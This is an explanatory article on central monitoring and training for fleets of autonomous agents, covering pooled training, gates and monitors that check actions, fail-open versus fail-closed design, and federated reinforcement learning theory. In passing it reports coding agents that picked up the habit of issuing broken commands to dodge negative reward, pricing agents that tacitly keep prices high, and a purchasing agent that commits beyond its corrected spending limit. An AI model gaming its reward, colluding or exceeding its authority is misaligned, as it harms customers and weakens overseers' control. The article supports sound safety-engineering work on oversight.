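# Central monitoring of fleets of autonomous agents: sharing training and preventing harm

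## What a central service for a fleet of agents does

A central service for a fleet of autonomous agents is a shared computer system that collects reports of what the agents observe and do. It stores this data and trains models on it, and in some designs it also checks actions before they take effect. The agents may be warehouse robots, driverless cars, or programs that write code and manage files. A *fleet* is many such agents under one operator, usually doing similar work in parallel. Unlike the members of a team, they need not share a goal. For example, a thousand coding agents can each work for a different, unrelated customer.

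A central service for a fleet of agents can do two jobs. One is pooled training, which lets each agent learn from what happened to all the others as well as from its own experience. The other is checking actions before agents carry them out, which makes it easier to stop an agent from, for example, deleting the wrong database. The two jobs can share a database, but they run at very different speeds, and a service can do either one without the other.

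### Agents, environments and harm

An *agent* is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions with little or no step-by-step human instruction. *Autonomous agents*, from the engineering association IEEE, applies the term to software processes, robots and combinations of the two. The *Agentic AI addendum* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency describes an agent that acts "within assigned permissions and constraints" and learns from feedback only "when permitted". A program whose rules never change can therefore be an agent, and it can do as much damage as one that learns.

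The *environment* is whatever the agent's actions can change. In *The Future of Agentic AI*, the DRCF, a forum in which UK regulators work together on digital matters, counts both other software systems and the physical world as part of it. For an agent that manages files, the environment is the disks and, indirectly, the people who need the files on them.

An agent never sees the whole environment. *EP 3467717 A1*, a European patent application with a priority date of October 2017, describes the usual arrangement. At each step, the environment is in one of many possible states and sends the agent a signal with data about that state. The agent turns the signal into an action, which changes the state. The signal is only "indicative" of the state, so it can omit important information. For example, it may show that a folder is large and old but not whether a backup exists.

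A *policy* is the rule or trained model by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. *Agents*, a documentation page for the machine-learning toolkit MLPro, describes two kinds of policy, deterministic and probabilistic. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, while a probabilistic policy assigns a probability π(*a* | *o*) to each possible action *a* given the observation *o*, then draws an action from those probabilities.

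In *reinforcement learning* the policy comes from trial and error. The agent acts and receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and a training program shifts the policy towards actions that earned more reward. The aim is to maximise the total reward over a whole task, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, so an action that scores badly now can still be right if it leads to better scores later. The total accounts for damage only if somebody has included it in the reward. The training data consist of *trajectories*, each a record of one agent's observations and actions in order during a task (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on), with the rewards where the service has them.

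*Harm* to the environment means damage that is impossible to undo, or that takes a lot of money or work to undo. A payment to the wrong account usually counts, and so does an email that discloses a password, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. A draft with a mistake in it, which a person reads and throws away, does not count. The type of action is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. Deleting a folder, for example, is harmful only if there is no other copy, such as a backup. Each operator has to decide how much money or work counts as a lot, perhaps by setting a limit in money or in hours of repair. The definition also excludes some things that people reasonably object to, such as a steady stream of small annoyances that are each easy to put right.

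### One record through the loop

For example, agent 417 in a fleet might have the job of keeping a company's servers from running out of disk space. It observes a disk that is 96% full and a list of the folders on it. Its policy selects the action of deleting a large folder of temporary files that nobody has opened for a year. After the deletion, the disk is 71% full.

The agent sends the service a record of what it observed, what it did and what the disk looked like afterwards, along with the time and its policy version. The service adds the record to the agent's trajectory and assigns a reward of, say, 1, because the disk has room again and nobody has complained. Then it extracts *features*, reducing the raw record to a few quantities that a model can learn from, here the folder's size, its age and the date someone last opened it.

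That night, a training run uses this record and many thousands of others to make the policy slightly more likely to delete large folders that nobody opens. The service then sends this *shared policy*, a single policy trained on data from many agents, back to all of them. Agent 802, on another customer's server, is now also more likely to delete such folders, without having learned to do so by its own trial and error.

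Agent 802 soon finds a large folder that nobody has opened for a year. It holds the only copy of the customer's tax records. The policy proposes deleting the folder.

The proposed deletion stops before it reaches the disk at a *gate*, the point where an action waits until a check allows, changes or refuses it. The check here relies on a *monitor*, which is any program or model that judges whether an agent's behaviour is harmful. The monitor finds no backup, so the gate refuses the deletion. (A *shield* is a gate that engineers derive from a formal safety rule and that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one.) Agent 802 receives the refusal as a new observation and moves the folder to cheaper storage instead. A correction like this, whether from a person or a check, is an *intervention*. It goes into the store like any other record, and the next training run can use it.

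Pooled training had worked as intended until the refusal. The lesson correctly learned on the first server was false on the second, and the features gave no way to distinguish the two cases. The check worked because the monitor had information about the missing backup that the agent's observation did not include. If the monitor had seen only the folder's size and age, it would have needed better judgement than the policy to reach a better answer, and it is not obvious where that judgement would have come from.

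### Training without checking

The training half of this loop goes back at least to 2004, when Mitkas, Symeonidis and colleagues presented Agent Academy in *An Agent Framework for Dynamic Agent Retraining*. Agent Academy is a framework for building agents that keep learning from one another's records. They complained that no existing tool could store and analyse the past activities of a whole society of agents and use the results to retrain individual members while they ran. They expected even agents with unrelated functions to benefit from each other's findings.

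Agent Academy has four parts. A factory creates untrained agents. A repository holds records of their behaviour, decisions and surroundings, which a data-collection module keeps up to date. A data miner searches the repository for patterns and represents them as decision trees, association rules or neural networks. A training module converts these patterns into if-then rules and loads them into the agents. This is data mining rather than reinforcement learning, since no reward drives it, but both collect records in a shared store and use them to update the agents' behaviour.

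The worked example is a system that sends air-quality alerts to asthma patients, hospitals and public authorities. It uses hourly readings from 25 stations in the Valencia region of Spain. When the agent that predicts hazards needs a better strategy, it requests one from the training module. The data miner fetches past examples for that location, builds a new decision structure from them and sends it back, and the agent applies the new rules to the current readings. If the rules call for an alarm, it goes to another agent, which determines whom to alert and by what channel.

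No step in this sequence holds an alarm back for a separate check. Mitkas and colleagues do consider a mistaken alarm, in which the system texts an official at four in the morning because it has overrated the urgency. They would retrain the component at fault on feedback from users. As a safeguard, complaints from individuals change the stored data only once they pass a threshold, while those from public institutions count directly. But all of this happens after the alarm has gone out, which may be good enough for a needless text message but would be no remedy for the tax records. The paper gives no measurements of whether retrained agents did better than untrained ones, so it is evidence that people had worked out the design by 2004, but not that the design was effective.

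*Autonomous Agent System* (2019), a patent numbered EP 3454259 with a UK priority date of 12 September 2017, covers a more general version. According to the European Patent Office's entry, each agent operates using a computational model and sends its data to a central system. The central system extracts features from the data, stores them as records and trains models on the records. The records are pooled, so when an agent asks for a new model, the system can send one trained on records from any of the agents, even if none came from the agent that asked.

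The abstract does not mention any way to judge whether an action is harmful or to stop one. It uses "central monitoring system" once, for the place where agents send their data, and "central modelling system" everywhere else. Monitoring here means receiving data, so a buyer who sees the word in a product description may want to ask what the seller means by it. The idea of central training from many sources predates 2017. The search report lists a 2015 paper by Arun Nair and colleagues, *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, among the earlier documents relevant to the application. The Office still granted the patent in November 2022.

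Makers of driverless vehicles had a practical reason to train centrally. In about 2017, the trade magazine *Unmanned Systems Technology* explained that the hardware expected over the next several years would not be powerful enough for a neural network to learn inside the vehicle. The alternative being considered was for cars to send images and speeds to a large network in the cloud, which would calculate new weights (the numbers that determine a network's behaviour) for the smaller network on board.

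The training loop has since become much faster for software agents. In *Real-time RL for Composer*, Cursor describes training its coding agent on live use and producing a new checkpoint, a saved version of the model, every five hours. It argues for live data on the grounds that computers are fairly easy to simulate but users are not, so training in simulation always carries some error about how people behave. However, training on live use exposes real users to the agent's mistakes as it learns by trial and error. daily.dev's summary, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, credits the loop with measurable gains but also reports that models picked up bad habits from it, such as issuing broken commands because these avoided a negative reward. In Cursor's account of the production setting, a person oversees and directs the agent, which provides a check separate from the training loop.

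### Checking without training

A central service can also prevent harm without sharing training. For example, a rule that blocks the deletion of any folder without a backup needs no training data, and it works on agents whose policies never change.

*Secure Distributed System Using Blockchain For Self-policing Of Autonomous Agents*, a US patent application on USPTO.report, claims a system in which many devices contribute observations of one another to a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter afterwards. A processor uses the ledger to determine how a given device has been behaving and compares that with a criterion for the device. If the behaviour fails the criterion, a response system acts to inhibit it. The claimed system uses the pooled observations only to judge behaviour, not for training. It does not strictly need a central service, since a device can hold part of the ledger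 itself. Because the system responds to behaviour that others have already observed, it may act too late to prevent the first harmful act, a delay that a gate avoids by making every action wait.

A gate makes actions wait for a check, and this delay explains much of the practical difference between sharing training and preventing harm. Training can run overnight, and if the training system breaks down for a day, the agents carry on with yesterday's policy and little is lost. A check has to finish in the time a single action can wait, and if it breaks down, the agents are stuck or unsupervised within seconds. The operator has to decide beforehand whether an unavailable check lets actions through (*fails open*) or stops them (*fails closed*).

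### An invented fleet

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 software agents that each take 200 actions a day, and 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, meaning it does damage that is hard or impossible to undo. The fleet then takes 200,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful. Later sections use these made-up figures to calculate how much each job can do.

At this rate, a single agent causes an average of one harmful action every 50 days, over which it takes 10,000 actions. If each action carries the same independent risk, about 37% of the agents will cause no harm in their first 50 days. An agent that learned only from its own mistakes would have almost nothing to learn from, while the central store would hold about 20 examples by the end of the first day and about 7,300 after a year.

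The same numbers also show a limit to what training can prevent. If this fleet got a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor does, and its agents worked around the clock, they would take about 41,700 actions between checkpoints, of which about four would be harmful. Even a training method that learned perfectly from every mistake could learn from those four only after they had happened, so preventing them requires a check that runs before each action.

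Two rates with very different denominators determine how good such a check is. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful actions that a monitor flags, here out of 20 a day. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that it flags, here out of 199,980 a day.

The figure of 20 harmful actions a day is an average, and the daily count varies more when agents share a policy. If a thousand agents receive the same flawed update overnight, they may all make the same mistake the next morning, whereas agents with separate policies would tend to make separate mistakes. A fleet with a shared policy could therefore go a week with hardly any harmful actions and then have several hundred in one morning.

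## Deciding what to centralise

An operator setting up a central service decides separately whether to store the fleet's records in one place, train a single policy on them, monitor the agents from the centre, and let the centre stop an action. Any of these functions can stay with the agents while the others move to the centre. Agent Academy, for instance, stored records and trained centrally but left its agents free to send alarms. The Digital Transformation Agency describes a central "control tower" for observing the whole system, but puts approvals at checkpoints along the agents' workflow.

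Records for storage or training can arrive late, but monitoring needs them while somebody can still act on them. To stop an action, the central service must also control the route by which the agent reaches its environment. An agent that holds its own password to a database can delete a table even after the service has refused permission. The power to stop actions therefore depends at least as much on who holds the passwords and network connections as on how good the monitor is.

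### Four arrangements

With *central training and free local action*, each agent runs its own copy of the shared policy and acts without central approval. It sends its records afterwards, so the centre can only correct the policy for future actions.

With a *central gate*, an agent sends each proposed action to the centre, along with whatever the monitor needs to judge it, and waits for the answer. The invented fleet would send its 200,000 daily actions as requests, or about 2.3 a second. That is a light load if the check only looks up whether a backup exists. But 1,000 vehicles that each choose an action ten times a second would send 10,000 requests a second. (A central shield reaches its limit sooner, because the joint situations it has to cover multiply with every agent added.)

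With *local gates and central rules*, the check runs on the agent's own machine or close to it. The centre writes the rules, sends them out and collects records of what each gate allowed or refused. Agent 802's gate could apply the rule against deleting a folder without a backup by checking for the backup on the customer's own network.

A local gate checks only its own agent's actions, so it can't detect harm that builds up across many agents. Suppose 100 agents each propose to pay $9,000 to the same new account, and each local gate allows payments up to $10,000. All 100 payments go through, for a total of $900,000. A central gate could detect the repeated account number after the first few. With local gates, the pattern appears only when the records reach the centre. If that takes five minutes, and a new rule takes another five to reach the gates, the hypothetical fleet will have performed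 about 1,400 more actions by then.

With *peers and no hub*, agents send records, warnings or trained models directly to one another. One machine's failure cannot cut off information to the whole fleet, but the traffic can grow quickly. If each of *n* agents reads every other agent's answer, the group exchanges *n*(*n* − 1) messages per round (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*). For 1,000 agents that is 999,000 messages, against 1,000 if each agent reports once to a hub. Agents can instead send messages to only a few neighbours, but then information spreads more slowly, and nobody can be sure that every agent has withdrawn a bad rule.

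| Arrangement | Delay before an action | If the centre is unavailable | Privacy | View across agents | Cost of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central training, free local action | None | Agents keep their last policy | Records leave the agent, but the operator can strip out details first | Whole fleet, after the event | Storage and training grow with the records |
| Central gate | Network round trip plus the check | Actions stop or go unchecked | Details leave before every action, and the monitor may need the sensitive ones | Whole fleet, before the event | The centre must have capacity for the busiest moment |
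| Local gates, central rules | The check only | Gates keep their last rules | Raw observations can stay local | Whole fleet, but late | Each agent needs its own gate, while the centre handles rules and records |
| Peers, no hub | None, or a local check | There is no centre to lose | No single store to break into, but many copies | Partial, unless everyone shares everything | Messages can grow with the square of the fleet |

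An operator can also combine these. For example, local gates could handle most actions and a central gate could handle large payments, where a view across agents is most useful and a short delay does little harm.

### How long an action can wait

A vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) covers 3 metres during a network round trip of 200 milliseconds. If the monitor takes another two seconds to reach a judgement, as a call to a large language model might, the vehicle has covered 33 metres by the time the answer arrives. The answer is also based on a scene that has since changed, perhaps because a pedestrian has stepped into the road.

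Steering and braking therefore need a local check. The centre can still make less urgent decisions about the same vehicle, such as whether it should enter a flooded district or switch to a new version of the policy.

An office agent can usually delay a payment for several seconds without anyone noticing, and it can often wait much longer. The Digital Transformation Agency lists payments, entitlements and mass notifications among the sensitive actions that a person should approve beforehand. Even if all 200 of an office agent's daily actions went through a central gate, a 200-millisecond round trip for each would add only 40 seconds to its day.

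How fast an agent's environment changes matters more than whether the agent is a robot or a program. A warehouse robot can often stand still while it waits for a response, but a share price may move while a trading program waits. The average delay can also be misleading, because a few responses may take much longer. Suppose a round trip usually takes 200 milliseconds, but one in a thousand takes two seconds. A vehicle that sends ten requests a second would get a slow response every 100 seconds on average, and at 15 metres per second it would travel 30 metres while it waited.

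### When the check is unavailable

Eventually a gate will fail to get a judgement on an action. It can then fail open (let the action through) or fail closed (hold it), and neither is right for every action. Suppose the agents in the invented fleet work around the clock and the check is down for an hour. In that hour they propose about 8,300 actions, of which on average 0.8 are harmful. Failing closed would hold up thousands of harmless actions to prevent, on average, less than one harmful one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the harmful action would do.

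Let *p* be the share of actions that are harmful, *q* the monitor's detection rate, *H* the average cost of a harmful action and *d* the cost of holding one action until the check returns. Failing open costs about *pqH* per action, since a working check would have caught only the share *q* of the harm. Failing closed costs about *d*. So failing closed is cheaper when

*pqH* > *d*, or equivalently *H* > *d*/(*pq*).

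With *p* = 1/10,000 and a detection rate of 80%, failing closed is worthwhile only when *H* exceeds 12,500 times *d*. If holding an action costs $1, the average harmful action must cost more than $12,500. But the share of harmful actions differs greatly between types of action. If one folder deletion in 100 is harmful, the threshold for deletions falls to $125, and losing a customer's tax records would easily cost more than that. Reading a disk's free space does practically no harm, so it can fail open.

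This calculation probably understates the risk of failing open. It uses an average, and the check may be down on the morning when a flawed shared policy causes harm. A gate that fails open also gives an attacker a reason to disable the check. For payments, emails to outsiders and deletions without a backup, failing closed is the safer default. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, make a similar distinction for normal operation, where automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions but a person still needs to review irreversible ones.

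Failing closed only works if doing nothing is safe. A moving car keeps going if the gate withholds the next steering command, so failing closed has to mean a fallback that the car can carry out alone, such as slowing down and pulling over. Actions meant to prevent damage, like emergency braking or cancelling a stolen password, should fail open because holding them causes harm. Stopping a long sequence halfway can also cause harm, such as when an agent is moving a database and the interruption leaves it unusable, so the gate should hold the whole sequence before its first step.

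Local gates are a compromise because they can keep applying the last rules they received. The operator must decide how old those rules may get. A gate might accept day-old rules for moving files but stop approving payments after ten minutes out of contact.

### Comparisons of central and decentralised groups

Researchers have compared centrally organised and decentralised groups of language-model agents in controlled experiments. In these experiments, the centre hands out work and combines the results, but does not watch for harmful actions. The experiments therefore provide only indirect evidence about central monitoring, though they are relevant to delay, bottlenecks and the spread of mistakes.

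In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five ways of organising agents and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same throughout.

One of the five set-ups was a lone agent. In independent groups, the agents never communicated, and a final step joined their outputs together without comparing them. In decentralised groups, the agents debated with one another in rounds. Central groups had an *orchestrator*, a lead agent that divided up the work and checked the results before combining them. Hybrid groups had an orchestrator and some direct messages between the other agents. These are the averages that Kim and colleagues report:

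| | Lone agent | Independent | Decentralised | Central | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Reasoning turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Error amplification, estimated from logs | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

On average, centrally coordinated groups took nearly four times as many turns as a lone agent and completed about as many tasks, but results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, central coordination raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because separate agents could research company filings, news and operations at the same time. In a planning task set in the game Minecraft, it cut the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. A lone agent could make an item in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. The central group assigned one agent to research the recipe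 and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory.

The bottom row, which gives 4.4 for central groups and 17.2 for independent ones, uses the text in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. It does not count wrong results, so it supports a central check less strongly than the gap suggests. Independent groups failed 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% rate for lone agents, while central groups failed 54%. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other measures of coordination, error amplification had no statistically significant relationship with performance. The experiment suggests that some checking is better than joining outputs unchecked, but it gives little reason to think that the checking has to be central, because debate between peers did about as well.

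Central groups did better on one kind of error that matters for monitoring, which is failing to use a fact the group had already established. The rate was 8.3% in central groups, 11.2% in decentralised ones and 24.1% in independent ones. This fits the idea that a centre sees connections that separate agents miss, although the facts concerned the task, not harm.

This experiment used models from 2025, and its most robust finding is that groups help less as the lone agent gets better. When the lone agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents tended to make results worse. Mao and colleagues used much newer models and still found a benefit from groups, but their system, DeLM, has a different design. It has no lead agent, and the agents share a task list and a record that they can add to but not delete from. Each agent claims a task, posts its findings and dead ends, and uses what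 the others have posted. DeLM therefore centralises storage and leaves decisions to the agents, whereas the decentralised groups in the earlier experiment had to debate in rounds.

Mao and colleagues tested DeLM on ten long command-line tasks, running each three times. Using Claude Opus 5.5, two DeLM agents scored 93.3% and took 65 minutes on average. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 81.7% in 131 minutes working alone, and 80.0% in 139 minutes as a lead agent with helpers. On one of these tasks, the lead agent spent 73% of its time waiting for its helpers. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, DeLM scored 85.0%, and OpenAI's coding agent scored 71.7% with or without helpers.

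Most of DeLM's speed advantage seems to have come from the shared record. When the researchers replaced it with direct messages between the two agents, DeLM's advantage over a lone agent fell from 2.02 times to 1.03 times with Claude Opus 5.5, and from 1.54 to 1.09 with GPT-6 Astra. However, they tested only ten tasks, and they picked ones that take a lone agent a long time, where sharing is most likely to help. With GPT-6 Astra, DeLM's results varied between runs by about as much as its lead over the alternatives.

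On a separate set of ten programming tasks, Claude Code's score fell from 71.7% to 50.0% when it used helpers. Many failed runs timed out or submitted nothing, often because the lead agent held back the final version while waiting for helpers. A central gate that stalls could block a fleet's finished work in the same way. DeLM also tended to score slightly lower with four agents than with two. Mao and colleagues attribute this partly to defects in shared components, which can spoil several agents' work at once, as a flawed shared policy can in a fleet. That explanation is tentative because the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

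Both lines of work suggest that coordination takes much more work as groups grow. Kim and colleagues fitted the total number of turns to 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724 for *n* agents, so going from four agents to eight roughly triples the turns. They tested no group larger than nine. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for groups that build applications, where the text processed per agent was lowest at around eight agents and rose after that.

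Those groups were working on one job and had to talk to finish it, so their results don't show that a central service can handle only eight agents. A thousand agents with unrelated customers have little to discuss, so the work of checking their actions one by one should grow roughly in line with the number of actions. That work grows faster if the monitor also looks for suspicious combinations, since 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs.

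### When agents belong to different organisations

A central gate needs an operator who can install it, demand the records and enforce a refusal. An operator has that authority only within its own organisation. Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with nobody in charge.

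They give the example of a company whose purchasing agent negotiates with suppliers' sales agents over several days. The company has authorised it to spend $20,000. Partway through, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees a deal above the new limit. If both agents belonged to one company, a manager could cancel the deal. Here the supplier is a separate company that may already have shipped the goods, so the buyer has to go through a dispute process.

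Each organisation therefore needs a gate at its own border that checks an agent's current authority at the moment the agent commits to something. The organisations can agree that both agents must confirm the terms in a fixed format before closing a deal, and that a clearance period will give people time to cancel it. They can also agree to keep cryptographically signed logs of what their own agents did, with shared identities so that an investigator can join the logs together later. A signature shows that an organisation stands by its record, but not that the events took place. Reid and colleagues present these measures as options that could work in principle, and do not report trials of them.

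Some harm is visible only to someone who can see all the agents. Suppose several shops let agents set their prices in an online marketplace. Each agent learns that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, so prices settle above the competitive level without the agents sending each other messages. Each shop's monitoring shows an agent doing its job well, and the shop has little reason to complain because it is making more money. The marketplace can see every price and could pause trading when prices move together suspiciously, so it is in effect a central monitor that the shops accept as a condition of taking part. A central monitor doesn't always need access to all the underlying data. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift in which 13 banks jointly improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

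The open internet has no marketplace to do this. Nobody can require an agent to identify itself, hand over its records or shut down, and Reid and colleagues write that the infrastructure to monitor populations of agents there does not yet exist. Peers can share warnings, but it is hard to know how many of them are independent. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. If agents decide whom to trust by counting reports, one person with enough accounts can outvote everyone else.

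An organisation in this position can still control its own agents. It can treat all outside input as untrusted, choose which outside agents its own may deal with, and cap how much its own agents spend and how fast they act. These measures limit its own losses but don't prevent harm between other people's agents. The organisation may not have chosen this position. If a company builds a service agent for human customers and one of them sends an agent of their own, the company is then dealing with an agent it doesn't govern.

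## Cutting training cost by pooling experience

An operator that stores its fleet's records in one place can use them to train a single policy for every agent. How much this saves depends on which cost the operator is counting. There are five:

- *Experience per agent* is the number of actions each agent takes before the policy is good enough.
- *Total experience* is that number added up over the fleet.
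- *Elapsed time* runs from the start of training to a usable policy.
- *Computing* covers running and updating the models, along with storage and network traffic.
- *Human labour* includes demonstrating the task, correcting mistakes, labelling results and putting the environment back in order between attempts.

Suppose a policy for clearing disks needs a million recorded actions. One agent from the hypothetical fleet, at 200 actions a day, would need 5,000 days, or almost 14 years. A thousand agents pooling their records would need five days, and each would contribute only 1,000 actions.

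The fleet still takes a million actions in total, and learning from them takes about as much computing as if one agent had taken them all. If a person has to label every action, there are still a million labels. At a rate of 1 harmful action in 10,000, the fleet still takes 100 harmful actions, but now within five days.

Pooling takes less total experience than having every agent in the fleet learn the same lesson separately, which would take a billion actions. But an operator of software agents can usually train one agent and copy it, and compared with that, pooling mainly saves time.

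### What the agents send

With *shared replay data*, agents send their trajectories to a central store, which a training program samples, often using the same record many times. With *parameter sharing*, all the agents run the same network weights, so whatever the network learns from one agent's experience applies to all of them. They can still act differently because they observe different things. With *federated learning*, each agent trains its own copy of the policy on its own records, which stay with the agent, and sends the new weights to a server. The server averages the weights and sends the average back.

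Khodadadian, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons for sending weights instead of records: records can overload a slow network, and they can expose private data. Sending weights does not always reduce traffic, however. An update contains a number for every weight, so an agent with a large model and few records would send less by sending the records. It also protects privacy only partly, since the weights depend on the records and may disclose something about them. A central monitor cannot search records that never leave the agents, so an operator who wants both pooled training and central checking may have to collect them anyway.

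Nair and colleagues (2015) introduced Gorila, a design that combines shared replay with shared weights. The European Patent Office listed their paper against the *Autonomous Agent System* patent. In Gorila, many copies of an agent act in parallel, learning programs draw on the stored experience, and a central server sends updated weights back to the copies. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes several later systems that developed this loop. Ape-X prioritises some records in the shared store, IMPALA corrects for agents still running an older policy than the one in training, and SEED RL moves the choice of actions to the centre. In 2017, Gu and colleagues had several robots contribute to training at their own pace, and QT-Opt applied a similar method to grasping on a large scale.

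Agents can also share experience without sharing a policy. In shared experience actor-critic, which Christianos and colleagues proposed in 2020, each agent keeps its own policy but learns from the other agents' trajectories as well as its own. A record from another agent needs a correction, because a different policy chose the action. The usual correction is to weight the record by

π₈₀₂(*a* | *o*) / π₄₁₇(*a* | *o*),

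the probability that the learner (here agent 802) would have taken the action, divided by the probability that agent 417 had of taking it. If agent 417 deletes a folder with probability 0.8 and agent 802 would do so with probability 0.2, agent 802 gives the record a weight of 0.25. The weight can also be very large. If agent 417 had only a 1% chance of taking an action that agent 802 would take half the time, the record counts 50 times, and a single fluke can distort the training. One of Khodadadian and colleagues' theorems puts a price on this: the bound on the experience needed grows with at least the fourth power of the largest such ratio, so doubling the ratio multiplies the bound by 16 or more.

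### When pooling makes an agent worse

A simple model shows when other agents' records help. Suppose each agent wants to estimate one number, such as the average reward for deleting an old folder on its own server. It has *T* samples, and the noise in each sample has standard deviation *s*. If it uses only its own samples, its mean squared error is *s*²/*T*. If *N* agents pool their samples, the error becomes about

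*s*²/(*NT*) + *b*²,

where *b* is the bias, the gap between the fleet's average and the true value for this agent. Pooling shrinks the noise but does nothing about the bias. With *s* = 1, *T* = 100 and *N* = 100, the errors are:

| | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.05 | *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own samples only | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Pooled samples | 0.0001 | 0.0026 | 0.0101 |
| Average of the two estimates | 0.0026 | 0.0032 | 0.0051 |

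At a bias of 0.05, pooling cuts the error by almost three quarters. At 0.1 it makes the agent slightly worse off than if it had ignored the other 99. In general, pooling helps if

*b*² < (*s*²/*T*)(1 − 1/*N*).

Once *N* is large, adding more agents to the fleet hardly changes this condition. With *T* = 100, pooling would not be worthwhile for an agent whose bias is above 0.1, even in a fleet of a million agents.

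The amount of experience the agent already has matters much more. At a bias of 0.05, an agent's own estimate becomes more accurate than the pooled one after 396 samples. An agent that deletes four folders a day would reach that point in 99 days. Pooling is therefore most useful for new agents and for rare events such as harmful actions.

An operator can also pool partially. In the table, simply averaging an agent's own estimate with the pooled one halves the error at a bias of 0.1, where full pooling does worse than no pooling. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) cites theoretical work finding that full pooling, separate estimates and partial pooling can each do best, depending on how much and in what way the sites differ.

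Bias often comes from information missing from the policy's observations, such as the fact that agent 802's server has no backup. If the operator adds backup status to the observations, the shared policy can treat folders with and without backups differently. This removes much of the bias and could help more than doubling the fleet would.

The model's noise estimate is optimistic because it rests on the assumption that each agent's noise is independent. If the same network outage disturbs every agent's samples, averaging does not remove the disturbance. Even a correlation of 0.1 between agents raises the noise term in the example from 0.0001 to 0.0011.

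### What the theorems guarantee

The *s*²/(*NT*) term is easy to justify for independent samples. It is harder to justify in reinforcement learning, because each observation depends on earlier ones and the agent updates its estimates as it learns. Khodadadian and colleagues prove that the noise term still falls in inverse proportion to the number of agents.

One of the methods they analyse is temporal-difference learning, which estimates the *value* of each situation. That is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. After a step, the agent adds the reward it received to its estimate for the new situation, and it moves its estimate for the old situation part of the way towards that sum. A number α, the step size, determines how far. In the federated version, *N* agents do this separately, and every *K* steps a server averages their estimates.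 After *T* steps the expected squared error is at most

*C*₁(1 − *C*₀α)^*T*/α + *C*₂ατ²/*N* + *C*₃(*K* − 1)α²τ + *C*₄α³τ²,

where the *C*s are constants that depend on the problem and τ grows slowly as α shrinks. The first term is what remains of the starting error, and the second is noise, the only part that *N* divides. The third comes from waiting between averages, and it vanishes if the server averages after every step. The last is small when α is small.

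With suitable choices of α and *K*, each agent needs a number of steps proportional to 1/(*N*ε), ignoring logarithms, to reduce the error to ε. If one agent needs a million steps, a hundred agents need about 10,000 each, which is still about a million in total. The theorem therefore guarantees less experience per agent, but not less overall. The agents need to contact the server only about 100 times.

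This result requires a small enough step size and agents that all face the same environment. The right step size can also depend on constants that nobody knows in advance. Naskar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Free Federated TD Learning with Markov Noise in Heterogeneous Environments*, remove that dependence and still obtain an error proportional to 1/(*NT*), again ignoring logarithmic factors.

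When environments differ, averaging can fail even to find the best answer for the average agent, because each agent drifts towards its own answer between averages. *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments* (Wang, Yang and Su, 2024) finds that if *K* agents average their estimates every *E* steps, the speed-up is proportional to the number of agents as long as *K*(*E* − 1) stays below a threshold. Above it, performance deteriorates significantly. A larger fleet therefore has to communicate more often. If the threshold were 1,000, for example, 100 agents could go 10 steps between averages, but 1,000 agents would have to average after every step.

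Several methods correct the drift. *Achieving Tighter Finite-Time Rates for Heterogeneous Federated Stochastic Approximation under Markovian Sampling* (Zhu, Heath and Mitra, 2025) notes that earlier bounds, like the simple model, combined a noise term that fell with the number of agents and a bias term that grew with the differences between them. Its method changes each agent's update so that the bias term disappears, while the noise still falls in proportion to the number of agents. *Towards Fast Rates for Federated and Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also claims a speed-up without the bias, for methods that adjust a policy directly.

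But these methods find the answer for the average agent, and *b* in the simple model is the distance between that answer and the agent's own. *SCAFFLSA* (2024), which corrects drift in linear problems, gives the example of a population that lives half in the city and half in the countryside. A shared estimate describes the whole population better than an estimate from either half alone, but it may still describe city life poorly.

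Other methods give each agent its own solution and use the rest of the fleet only to reduce noise. In *Personalized Collaborative Learning with Affinity-Based Variance Reduction* (2025), collaboration multiplies the error by the larger of 1/*n* and δ, where *n* is the number of agents and δ measures how much their objectives differ, up to a maximum of 1. With 100 agents and δ = 0.2, the error falls to a fifth, the same as with five agents. *Best of Both Worlds in Federated LSA* (2026) describes a method that gets the full speed-up when agents are similar and learns at the rate of a lone agent when they are very different, without needing to know in advance which case applies. *On the Linear Speedup of Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning with Shared Representations* (2024) splits the model into features that the agents learn together and personal weights that each agent applies to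 them.

These proofs mostly concern value estimates in small or linear problems, and the more general ones assume a single well-behaved solution. They don't cover the large neural networks that control robots or write code, so the evidence for those has to come from experiments.

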